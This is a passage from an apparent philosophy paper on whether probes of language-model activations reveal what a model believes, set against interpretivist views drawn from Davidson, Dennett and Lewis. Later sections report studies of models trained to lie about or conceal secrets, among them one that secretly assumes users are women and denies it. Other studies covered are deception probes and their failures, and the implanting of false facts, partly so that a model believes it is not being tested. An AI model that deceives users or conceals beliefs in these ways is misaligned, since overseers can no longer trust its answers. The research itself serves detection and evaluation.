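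The same quantity yields 0.4 if she reads it differently. The sigmoid function turns a score of 1.39 into 0.8. On the first interpretation, the odds of rain are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. On the second, they are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3, which is one sixth as high. They stay one sixth as high after any new evidence, because evidence multiplies both odds by the same factor. Dividing odds by six means subtracting about 1.79 from the score, which gives −0.40, and the sigmoid turns that into 0.4. An instrument that reads 0.8 therefore needs only one constant changed to read 0.4, and its readings will continue to match the second interpretation as new evidence arrives.

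The researcher set that constant when she trained the probe to match labels of true and false. The probe gives her the agent's credences only if the agent is about as confident in sentences as it should be, given how often such sentences are true. This assumption is an application of the principle of charity. If she is entitled to it, she could often have used it to choose between the interpretations without the probe. For example, an agent that has read a reliable forecast of an 80 percent chance of rain should have a credence of 0.8 that it will rain.

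However, the probe does give her one new reason to prefer 0.8. Suppose that "It will not rain today" gets a score of −1.39, which the sigmoid converts to 0.2. If she subtracts 1.79 from this score too, the sigmoid gives about 0.04, and credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.04 in no rain don't add up to 1. To get the 0.6 that the second interpretation requires, she has to add 1.79 here instead of subtracting it. The first interpretation lets her read both scores with the same rule, while the second needs a different correction for each, depending on what she assumes the agent wants.

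This makes naturalness somewhat relevant after all. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are right that credences of 0.8 and 0.4 don't differ in naturalness, but the rules for reading them from the agent's activations do. Physicists have a similar reason to favor the Kelvin scale. At constant pressure, the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature in kelvins, while the formula for Celsius needs an extra constant. But a physicist who prefers Kelvin doesn't think Celsius readings are false, and a follower of Davidson could likewise deny that the 0.4 is false.

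Inner states can therefore break the tie only if we accept that, among interpretations that fit behavior equally well, the right one maps inner states to beliefs by the simplest rule. No probe can establish that principle. Lewis might have welcomed it, since his account of the defective calculator also needs some reason to prefer simple inner states. Davidson and Dennett would have no reason to accept it, because they would deny that there is a further fact about which of these interpretations is right. An interpretivist who accepts the principle can use readouts to help settle what an AI believes, but only when several interpretations fit its behavior equally well.

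The simplest rule also won't always be available. A network might never represent the chance of rain separately from how good or bad each outcome would be. It might store only the products, such as 0.8 × 5 = 4 for being out with an umbrella in the rain, which are all it needs to choose. Researchers can test for this by changing the forecast and the stakes one at a time and seeing which internal quantities change. If no internal quantity depends only on the forecast, a probe has no separate credence to read, and it remains open whether the credence is 0.8 or 0.4.

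## Whether belief probes meet an interpretivist's standards

Whether a network has a separate credence for a probe to read is an empirical question. So far, most experimenters have looked for something simpler, a state that marks sentences as true or false. They usually justify looking inside by saying that a language model's behavior gives an interpreter little evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a bare model only assigns probabilities to tokens, has no body and makes no long-term plans. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that representationalists have an easier task than interpretivists, because a model's behavior provides limited evidence while researchers have "perfect internal access" to the model.

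### How much behavior is there to interpret?

Economists can give people a reason to report their credences honestly. Someone who announces a credence of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the sentence is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person whose real credence is 0.7 can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars by announcing 0.7, but only 0.75 by announcing 0.5 or 0.9. A language model can't collect this money, just as it can't collect on the dollar bets that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss. Asking the model what it believes is no substitute. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a model answers such a question in whatever way fits its training, probably without inspecting its own states. The answer can also depend on what the prompt includes or leaves out.

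The claim that models offer little behavior was reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it doesn't fit the agents of 2026, which complete tasks that take a skilled person many hours. In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein describe coding agents that divide a goal into smaller ones, edit several files, run tests and change their approach when a plan fails. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that prints the wrong dates. It opens the file that handles time zones, prints an intermediate value, sees that the value is correct, and moves on to another file. An interpreter can say that the agent suspected the time zones and then changed its mind. Davidson wanted to watch a system deal with things before judging whether it thinks, and an observer can watch this agent do that, at least within a computer.

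Goldstein and Levinstein mention three features of agents that make it harder to ascribe beliefs and desires to them. A user sets the agent's goals, each session starts without memory of earlier ones, and training produces shallow dispositions that vary with the prompt. User-set goals matter less for belief than for desire, and may even help, because an interpreter who knows what the agent wants can more easily work out what it believes. This works only if the agent really wants what the user asked for, which researchers worried about deception can't take for granted. The lack of memory isn't a serious obstacle either, since a person who forgot everything overnight would still have beliefs during the day.

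The variation with prompts is a more serious problem, because if a small change of wording makes a model behave quite differently, there may be no stable pattern to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each session might count as a separate agent, so that the one playing chess wants to win and the one writing poetry does not. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the answers, some of which would then be insincere. An interpretivist can accept either reply, but only if it helps predict what the model does next.

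The evidence on prediction is mixed but encouraging. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tested whether a single number inferred from a model's outputs, interpreted as its degree of belief, predicts its answers to new prompts. It predicts them well for highly capable models, and predictions generally improve with capability. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which also takes an interpretational view of belief, argues that model beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. A model easily takes a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it.

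So the interpreter's main difficulty is now that behavior shifts with context, not that there is too little of it. Looking inside would help if the internal states were steadier than the answers, but access alone doesn't guarantee that they are. Researchers can read every number in a network without knowing what the numbers mean. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an image from Quine, in which gardeners trim several bushes into identical elephants although the twigs inside each one grow differently.

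### Four conditions on a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. They connect two of these, accuracy and coherence, with Davidson and Lewis, and the table adds the nearest counterparts of the other two.

| Condition | What it requires | Nearest interpretivist principle |
|---|---|---|
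| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on matters where the model should know the answer | Charity |
| Coherence | It is consistent across rephrasings, negations and combinations of sentences | Holism, and the demand that beliefs fit together |
| Uniformity | Researchers can decode it in the same way whatever the subject | None |
| Use | It guides the model's output in the way a belief would | Rationalization, in part |

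The accuracy criterion applies the principle of charity to a probe's readout instead of to a speaker. An interpreter starts by assuming that a stranger knows whether there is a chair in the room, not that she is right about monetary policy. Likewise, Herrmann and Levinstein test a representation on settled facts that the model had ample opportunity to learn, and leave out sentences such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct".

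Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition is closer to Davidson's charity than to Lewis's. Lewis would credit Karl with the mistakes we would have made given his evidence, as with the black swans. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a system should believe after reading much of the internet. Because they chose truth, a readout scores lower on accuracy when it correctly reports that a model believes a myth repeated throughout its training text. They allow that reasonableness may be the better test for a model trained on specially curated text.

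Coherence requires that if a probe gives "The cup is to the right of the dog" a high score, it also gives "The dog is to the left of the cup" a high score. The scores for a sentence and its negation should add up to about 1. A probe that can read "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also be able to read the two joined by "and". Coherence captures only part of what Davidson meant by holism, since it leaves out Kurt's desires and what he does about his umbrella. A probe's scores could be perfectly consistent yet unrelated to what the model does.

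Evidence about how a model uses a representation fills some of that gap. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model reads that it is raining, that you don't want to get wet, and that you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. It recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it had been using the representation as a belief.

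If a state meets all four conditions, and the use condition holds across a wide range of situations, the model will mostly act as the state would lead one to expect. The best interpretation of its behavior will then ascribe much the same beliefs. Davidson and Dennett could treat the state as an excellent indicator of the model's beliefs, but they would still say that the model has those beliefs because of the pattern in its behavior. On Lewis's later view, the state might be the belief itself, since it has the right effects in things of the model's kind.

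Suppose a model behaves just as well as one with a uniform representation of truth, but keeps track of truth in a different way for every subject. It fails the uniformity requirement, and Herrmann and Levinstein would say that it has beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Dennett would not think it lacked anything, because he never expected a belief to have a matching inscription inside the system. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity goes against the spirit of accounts like his, but defend it on practical grounds. If every subject needs its own decoder, researchers can't use the readout on subjects where they don't already know the answer.

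An interpretivist can therefore use the conditions to check a probe. If a probe satisfies accuracy, coherence and use, its results match interpretation wherever anyone has compared the two, and uniformity gives some reason to trust it in other cases.

### What the word "not" did to the early probes

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two kinds of probe on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion weights and 60 layers. The first kind was a small neural network taken from Azaria and Mitchell, who had collected 6,084 true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann trained these probes on all subjects but one and tested them on the subject left out, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning about only one subject. Then they negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't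 orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would get about 50 percent right.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, after more training | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies, after more training | 60% | 63% | 57% |

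The extra training data for the facts included the original facts and 550 labeled negations of statements about companies. The probes were therefore trained on "The earth orbits the sun", labeled as true, and on many sentences containing "not", but they still did little better than guessing. Whatever they detected correlated with truth in simple affirmative sentences but stopped doing so when the sentences changed.

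The second kind of probe, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no labels. It gives one score, p, to a sentence and another, q, to its negation. Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce (1 − p − q)² plus the square of the smaller score. The first term penalizes pairs that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes pairs in which neither score is close to 0. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe toward scores of 0 and 1 whatever the model's own confidence, so its scores can't be the model's credences.

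A probe can also reduce the penalty to zero by scoring every affirmative sentence 1 and every negated sentence 0, which makes it right only half the time. The probe did nearly this, because it had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, affirmative sentences received an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. Accuracy ranged from 50 to 57 percent, although Burns and colleagues had often reported more than 80 percent for other models and other kinds of text.

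In interpretivist terms, Azaria and Mitchell's probe relied on charity, and Burns and colleagues' probe relied on coherence. Even for a human speaker, neither principle alone is enough to find beliefs. Davidson's interpreter applies both at once to everything the speaker says and does.

### Editing the board inside an Othello network

The Othello experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues is the best early evidence that a network uses what a probe finds. The network was trained only on lists of moves such as F5, D6, C3, without the rules or a picture of the board, yet probes could identify the state of the board's 64 squares with an error rate of 1.7 percent.

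Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this result could arise even if the network had no representation of the board. The activations might merely store the list of moves, and the probe might have learned enough about Othello to work out the board from it. The edits to the activations described earlier count against this explanation, because the network changed its moves to fit the edited board even when those moves were illegal on the real one. It could also predict moves for boards that no legal game could reach. In a related test, the experimenters left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training games, and the network did just as well in games that began with it.

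An interpretivist can accept this as a good example of an inner state that functions as a belief. But the network does only one thing, in one game, so it is easy to test whether it uses the state. Representations of grammar are similarly easy to test. If researchers change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". A belief about Paris has no such fixed effect, since a model whose goal is to inform people will use it in the opposite way from one whose goal is to mislead them.

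### One truth direction or several?

Marks and Tegmark's truth directions were a better candidate for a general marker of truth. Their probes generalized across topics and sentence forms, and changing a model's activations along these directions changed whether it labeled a statement true. But the direction for affirmative sentences about cities seemed to differ from the direction for negated ones. One of Marks and Tegmark's hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various types of statement but have no single feature for truth.

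Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the difference with two directions. Along the general direction, true sentences lie on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain "not". The polarity-sensitive direction separates affirmative sentences in the same way but swaps the sides for negated ones. The invented numbers below show how a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can go wrong. In each pair, the first number is the position along the general direction and the second is the position along the polarity-sensitive one. The probe is the mass-mean probe from the earlier example with Rome and penguins, trained on the first two sentences.

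| Sentence | Polarity stronger | Score | General truth stronger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 10 | (2, 1) | 10 |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −2) | −10 | (−2, −1) | −10 |
| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −2) | −6 | (2, −1) | 6 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 6 | (−2, 1) | −6 |

When polarity is stronger, the true and false averages are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the probe's weights are 2 and 4. "Paris is not in Spain" scores 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6, so the probe classifies it as false. The probe classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated one incorrectly. When general truth is stronger, the weights are 4 and 2, and the probe classifies all four sentences correctly.

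*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found both situations within a single model, Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. It scored each probe by the probability that the probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every false sentence ranks above every true one. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities was nearly perfect on other affirmative sentences about cities, but in layers 4 to 10 it scored close to 0 on the negated sentences. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probe handled negation well.

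This makes the early failures look like weaker evidence against truth representations as such, but it doesn't fully explain them, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers of their model, not the early ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights on negated sentences from six topics, and suggests that the model matters more than the probe. However, it counts any score above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard for a tool meant to detect what a model believes.

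Counting and arithmetic were harder for truth probes than negation. *Testing the Limits* also used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, and equations with up to three operations. For these, truth became readable only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts transferred much less well. Truth directions were reliable mainly where the model could recall the answer. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the directions and could improve how well probes generalized to factual sentences. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained on one task failed on others, but training on more than 40 varied datasets improved their generalization.

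An interpretivist should not count every one of these failures against the probe. Someone who glances at "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13" has no opinion about it before doing the arithmetic. If a model hasn't done the arithmetic either, there is no belief to find, and a probe that returns nothing definite is right. But if the model reliably accepts such equations and acts on them, the probe has missed a belief. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by looking at the model's behavior.

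### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A readout can rely on information that the model never uses. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. A nephew who reverses the uncle's predictions will make excellent forecasts, but the uncle still buys shares according to his own predictions.

Recent experiments on use have given conflicting results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) extracted a general truth direction and several specific to one domain, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. It then pushed the activations of a Llama model with 8 billion weights backward along each direction while the model answered 1,024 factual questions. Most of the domain-specific directions affected the answers, on the whole considerably more than the general one did. The study concludes that a general direction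 may be enough for monitoring a model, but that reliably changing its behavior seems to require the specific ones. So the representations that do best on use do worse on uniformity, which is awkward for Herrmann and Levinstein but wouldn't trouble Dennett.

A direction that works in one context can have a different effect in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found a direction that made a model more inclined to answer "yes" to factual questions. Pushing along it had roughly that effect at the start of a conversation, but after a conversation about chakras, the same push made the model more inclined to answer "no" to questions on that subject. A researcher who had tested the intervention only on short prompts would have been wrong about what it did.

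Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at one time should relate to its beliefs later. People's beliefs change too, but usually in ways that their evidence explains. If a model's activations change during a conversation about chakras, an interpretivist would ask whether the model came to believe in chakras, started to play along with the user, or kept the same view and encoded it differently. The change in activations is compatible with all three. To tell which happened, a researcher would have to check, for example, whether the model still gives sensible medical advice to somebody else in the same conversation.

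Failures to find an effect are hard to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe could recover the truth perfectly from the activations of a model that never answered truthfully when dealing with a rival. Pushing the activations along the truth direction didn't produce one truthful answer in 1,000 episodes at any of the strengths first tested. If the push had made the model truthful 0.3% of the time, there would have been only about a 5% chance of seeing no truthful answers, so any effect was probably smaller than that. But because the model was never truthful to rivals even without the push, the experiment could detect only an increase in truthfulness, and couldn't show whether the direction was helping the model to choose its false answers.

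Positive results also need care. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. A probe that seems to read such a model's final answer early might only be detecting an answer the model is about to mention. The main test of whether the decoded state controlled behavior failed a check that the method was working, so the experimenters drew no conclusion from it. In a further exploratory test, they swapped the model's internal state just before it mentioned an answer. This greatly changed the next mention, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent without a swap. They add that even the change in the next mention is close to what one should expect, because that state must carry whatever the model needs to produce its next token.

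A good test has to rule out effects that come from disturbing the model in general. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes comparing how much a push along the probe's direction changes the probability of correct tokens with how much it changes the probability of random ones. If a push raises the log-probability of the correct answer, "Paris", by 0.9 and that of an unrelated word by 0.7, most of the effect is general disturbance, and only the difference of 0.2 counts as evidence that the model uses the direction to represent truth.

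On present evidence, an interpreter can learn something from a well-made probe about how a model will treat plain factual sentences in settings like those where researchers tested the probe. Nobody has shown that a single readout meets all four conditions for multi-step reasoning, long conversations or contested questions. An interpreter would most like help with these cases, because the model's behavior is harder to read there.

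### Must interpretability start from behavior?

Friedman and Duede think that better probes won't solve the problem. They apply their distinction between belief and acceptance to Herrmann and Levinstein's list of conditions. A defense lawyer, for example, can accept that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptances also guide output, occur in many domains and have to be fairly consistent, so a state could meet the conditions without being a belief. They argue that even designing a dataset that would let a probe separate beliefs from acceptances would be a research project.

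They propose studying what models do across a wide range of conditions before looking inside. Researchers would vary a model's training and standing instructions, the kinds of prompt it receives, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. They draw on Krakauer and colleagues (2017), who made a similar complaint about neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, because one has to see birds fly before asking what feathers contribute.

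Another of their examples concerns weakly electric fish, which locate objects by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied the fish by applying signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish catch prey, they realized that such signals mainly served communication and that prey produced much narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

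The best reply accepts the demand for varied conditions but points out that probe readings, like behavior, can be studied under them. Suppose researchers give a model a criminal case with either weak or strong evidence of innocence, and ask it to think about the case either as the defense lawyer or as a historian with nothing at stake. If the reading for "The defendant is innocent" rises with the evidence and stays the same in both roles, it behaves as belief should. If it rises whenever the model takes the lawyer's role, it behaves like acceptance. The test doesn't require the model to say anything.

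Such a test might even improve on observation alone. A model told that it is a defense lawyer will probably speak as one, and we can't tell from its words whether it believes them or is only playing the part. A probe that had passed in simpler cases could give some evidence of which is true.

This reply leaves one of Friedman and Duede's points unanswered. The test works only because we already know how belief and acceptance differ, and we learned that by watching people act. If the readings followed neither pattern, researchers would have to go back to the model's behavior to decide what, if anything, to call the state.

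Interpretivists who require behavioral evidence can also use internal evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that work on internal mechanisms is the largest part of the explanation, but they don't reject it, and their fish example supports a mixed approach. Researchers learned which signals to apply by watching the fish hunt, then found the filter by looking at how the fish processed those signals. Some research on AI agents already combines both kinds of evidence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses probes and changes to activations alongside inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions.

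## When the probe and the behavior disagree

Probes and observation are easy to combine until they conflict, and then somebody has to decide which to trust. The positions described so far agree about a model that lies, but they disagree about a model that always acts as if a sentence were true while a probe classifies the sentence as false. None has an easy answer for a model that treats a sentence as true in some settings and false in others.

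### A model with a secret

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained language models to hide things. One of these models treats every user as a woman. When a user asked it to translate an English sentence about going to the bakery into French, it chose the feminine form "allée", though nothing in the request showed the user's gender. But when asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information about their gender.

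Suppose a truth probe reads "false" as the model gives that reply. An interpretivist can accept this result, because it conflicts with only one reply and is consistent with the model's behavior as a whole. That behavior includes its translations as well as its denials, and the interpretation that fits all of it is that the model believes the user is a woman and conceals this. Believers sometimes lie, so a false denial belongs to the pattern. Lewis's principle that people normally say what they believe allows exceptions for deception and secrecy. Davidson and Dennett could ascribe the same belief for the same reason. A representationalist would ascribe it too, on the ground that an inner state caused both the feminine endings and the denial.

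For the interpretivist, the translations make the reading correct. Researchers who test lie detectors rely on the same kind of evidence. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts from a collection called Liars' Bench. In one part of the collection, a reply counts as a lie if the instructions told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. In another part, a reply counts as a lie if the model picks a different answer when the prompt puts it under no pressure. A high score on these data therefore means that a probe agrees with the model's answers elsewhere.

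A model trained to say something false isn't always lying. As Cooney and colleagues point out, a model trained to claim that the sky is green might come to believe it, or might learn the sentence as a reflex with no sense that it is false. An interpreter can distinguish these possibilities by asking related questions, such as which paint to buy for a landscape. A model that believed the claim would recommend green for the sky, while one with only a reflex would recommend blue. A lying model might also recommend blue, but would show some sign of trying to keep its answers consistent with the lie when the subject came up. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. When a probe failed to detect lying in such a model, the model may not have been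 lying.

To avoid this problem, they built 13 models and checked each for the secret belief by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers and by testing whether the belief carried over to tasks outside the training. The model with the bakery translation, for example, writes that it knows the user is female and should deny it. They acknowledge that this is circular, because "demonstrating an alternative belief is itself a form of lie detection". Researchers can build test cases only from lies they can already detect. Interpretivists would expect this, since they hold that the only way to establish what a model believes is to make sense of what it does.

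### How much weight a reading deserves

Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors. One was a second language model that read the first model's written reasoning, and the other three used the first model's activations or the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. When a prompt had told the model to lie, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 models with trained secrets, the two older detectors of these three fell to 0.52 and 0.50, while a new probe, which reads activations after the model is asked whether it lied, scored 0.65.

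These scores matter a great deal when a detector contradicts an interpreter. Suppose a researcher who has watched a model closely thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that a certain answer is a lie, and then a detector flags it. The table applies Bayes' theorem to this case for four detectors. The first two rows concern a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who reported that it caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and correcting it lowered the 96 percent to 73.2 percent. The third row assumes that the new probe catches lies at the same rate as it passes honest answers.

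| Detector | Share of lies it flags | Share of honest answers it flags | Chance that the flagged answer is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe, as first reported | 96% | 1% | 83% |
| The same probe, corrected | 73.2% | 1% | 79% |
| The new probe, on trained secrets | 65% | 35% | 9% |
| A detector at chance | 50% | 50% | 5% |

In the second row, for example, the chance is (0.05 × 0.732)/(0.05 × 0.732 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.79. If the detector is that reliable, the researcher should give up her view that the answer was sincere. If she is dealing with a secret that a model acquired in training, she should keep her view and perhaps look harder. So whether she should go by the detector or the model's behavior depends on how often the detector has been right about similar cases.

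The second language model, which read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained secrets, though partly because Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify them. An interpretivist can treat written reasoning as behavior, like the muttering of someone who thinks nobody is listening. On these models, the written reasoning was better evidence than the activations. Cooney and colleagues conclude that probes may still be useful alongside other tools, but that current detectors are far from supporting high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

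Better training data could improve the probes. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion weights. Probes trained in the standard way failed on answers in unfamiliar styles, but probes trained on varied styles ranked a deceptive answer above an honest one about 98 percent of the time, even in styles absent from their training data. Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the failures. Still, moving to a new style of answer is a smaller change than moving from lying on instruction to keeping a secret learned in training.

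### Planting a false belief

Researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false. They might want it to believe that nobody is testing it, for instance, because its behavior in a test is then better evidence of its behavior outside one. To check whether they have succeeded, they need a measure of belief, and several have measured both behavior and internal states. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. They tried writing the fact into the model's instructions, editing the weights that seemed to store the old fact, and synthetic document fine-tuning, in which another language model writes 40,000 articles, papers and textbook passages that take the fact for granted, and the researchers train Llama on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

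One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested the model's behavior by checking whether it used the fact when nobody mentioned it, for instance when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. They also told the model to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught", and had a second model argue with it for four turns. To examine the model's internal states, they used truth probes to check whether its activations for the false fact resembled its activations for things it had learned in the ordinary way.

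Editing the weights worked poorly, often changing one consequence of the fact but not others. One would expect this from Dennett's story of the brother in Cleveland, since a belief needs other beliefs to support it. The documents supplied this support. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones.

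The most informative result came from putting the false fact in the model's instructions. The model used the fact in most tasks, and the standard truth probes classified the false statements as true. But the model often gave up the fact when challenged, and Slocum and colleagues conclude that its underlying belief hadn't changed. The probe agreed with the model's answers to easy questions, but harder questions showed that both were a poor guide to its belief. For an interpretivist, this is a strong example of behavior correcting a probe's reading.

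The documents usually had a deeper effect, though less so for facts that conflict with basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe on a model with 8 billion weights, into which they had implanted 20 true and 20 false facts. They trained the probe on examples that included implanted facts and tested it on facts it had not seen. The table shows the results for facts implanted by documents.

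| Kind of false fact | Example | When challenged | Standard probe | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly survives | Mostly reads "true" | Can't tell it from a true fact |
| Earlier event | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly survives | Mostly reads "true" | Misses three of five |
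| Subtle error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly survives | Mostly reads "true" | Reads "false" |
| Glaring error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often breaks down | Less often reads "true" | Reads "false" |

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to make a model with 8 billion weights believe whatever appears between certain markers in its instructions. They trained it on documents about false facts, putting the relevant fact between the markers before each document, then tested it on facts it had not seen. Their belief rate is the share of answers that rely on the fact without mentioning the instructions as its source. On simple questions, this rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

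They examined the model's internal states with a "Jacobian lens", which converts activations in the middle layers into the words those activations make the model more likely to produce. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model answered. These words came up often when the original model dealt with a false fact and hardly ever when the trained model did, so the internal readout matched the behavior.

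Sutradhar and Roger define believing a fact as behaving as if one believes it, but also hold that behavior alone can't show whether a model believes. These claims are compatible if the definition covers all of a model's behavior, since researchers observe only part of it. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for acting on the fact and penalized it for naming the source. They warn that this could teach the model to stop mentioning its instructions without changing what it believes. An interpretivist can share that worry, because the reward makes the tested answers unrepresentative of what the model would do elsewhere. Researchers have good reason to give an internal readout more weight when training has targeted the behavior they examine, provided the model hasn't also been trained against the readout.

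### A reading that nothing in the behavior supports

The claim about Roman concrete comes close to a full conflict between probe and behavior. A model trained on the documents mostly uses the claim and defends it, yet the stricter probe classifies it as false. The probe results come from a smaller model than most of the behavioral results, so the comparison isn't exact. In a short account of the work, Slocum and colleagues suggest that when a probe succeeds in such a case, it is a sign that the model's representations "know" the truth, even if its behavior doesn't express it.

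The model might express the truth in some setting that nobody has tried. In that case the reading is useful evidence of unobserved behavior, and interpretivists can accept it as they accepted the reading on the user's gender. The philosophical dispute is about the other possibility, that the model would never express the truth in any setting.

Before interpreting a disagreement, one has to rule out that the probe is detecting something other than truth. Slocum and colleagues caution that a model may encode implanted facts differently without disbelieving them. They found that one of the stricter probes responded partly to how normal a statement was. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have relied on this difference.

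von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar faults in eight earlier probes for truth, lying and deception. In one test, the model has to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and a wrong one as "[11]", which obeys it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will prefer the wrong answer. Another test made false answers more likely than true ones, by showing the model examples in which false answers earned points. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests.

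Now suppose a researcher has ruled out all of this. Imagine a model that works out every baking question using 350°F. Its last few layers then convert each result into what someone who believed that cakes normally bake at 450°F would say or do, and the conversion never fails on any input. The probe classifies "Cakes normally bake at 450°F" as false, and an intervention shows that the model uses the 350°F state in its calculations.

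A representationalist can say that the model believes cakes bake at 350°F. The model has a state with that content and uses it to draw conclusions, even though its behavior never shows this. If the state had no effect on anything, a representationalist would not call it a belief, because it would not play the role of one. On this view, a probe can overrule behavior only when the state it detects affects the model's internal processing.

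Davidson and Dennett would say that the model believes cakes bake at 450°F. For Davidson, the right interpretation is the one that makes sense of all the model's conduct, even if it conflicts with a reliable instrument, as it did with the cerebroscope. For Dennett, the 350°F represented inside the model may interest an engineer, but anyone who predicted the model's behavior by assuming it believed in 350°F would be wrong every time. He can regard the machinery as a roundabout way of having an ordinary belief in 450°F, just as his two robots shared Mary's beliefs while computing differently.

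Lewis's answer depends on what the state does in other members of the model's kind. If the 350°F state normally leads to talk of 350°F, and the conversion occurs only in one strange conversation, the model still has the 350°F belief in that conversation, like the defective calculator that still has its number in the register. But Lewis insisted that "such failures cannot be too common". If the conversion happens in every conversation, the state no longer has its usual role, unless the kind also includes the original model that researchers modified to make this one. If it isn't clear how broad the kind is, the belief is indeterminate.

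The representationalist can also argue that if someone removed the last few layers, the model would start talking about 350°F, which suggests that it believed this all along. An interpretivist can reply that total behavior includes what a system would do in other circumstances, but not what it would do after parts of it were removed. What a Muscovite would say freely if Stalin fell reveals his opinion, but odd things a person says after a brain operation may not.

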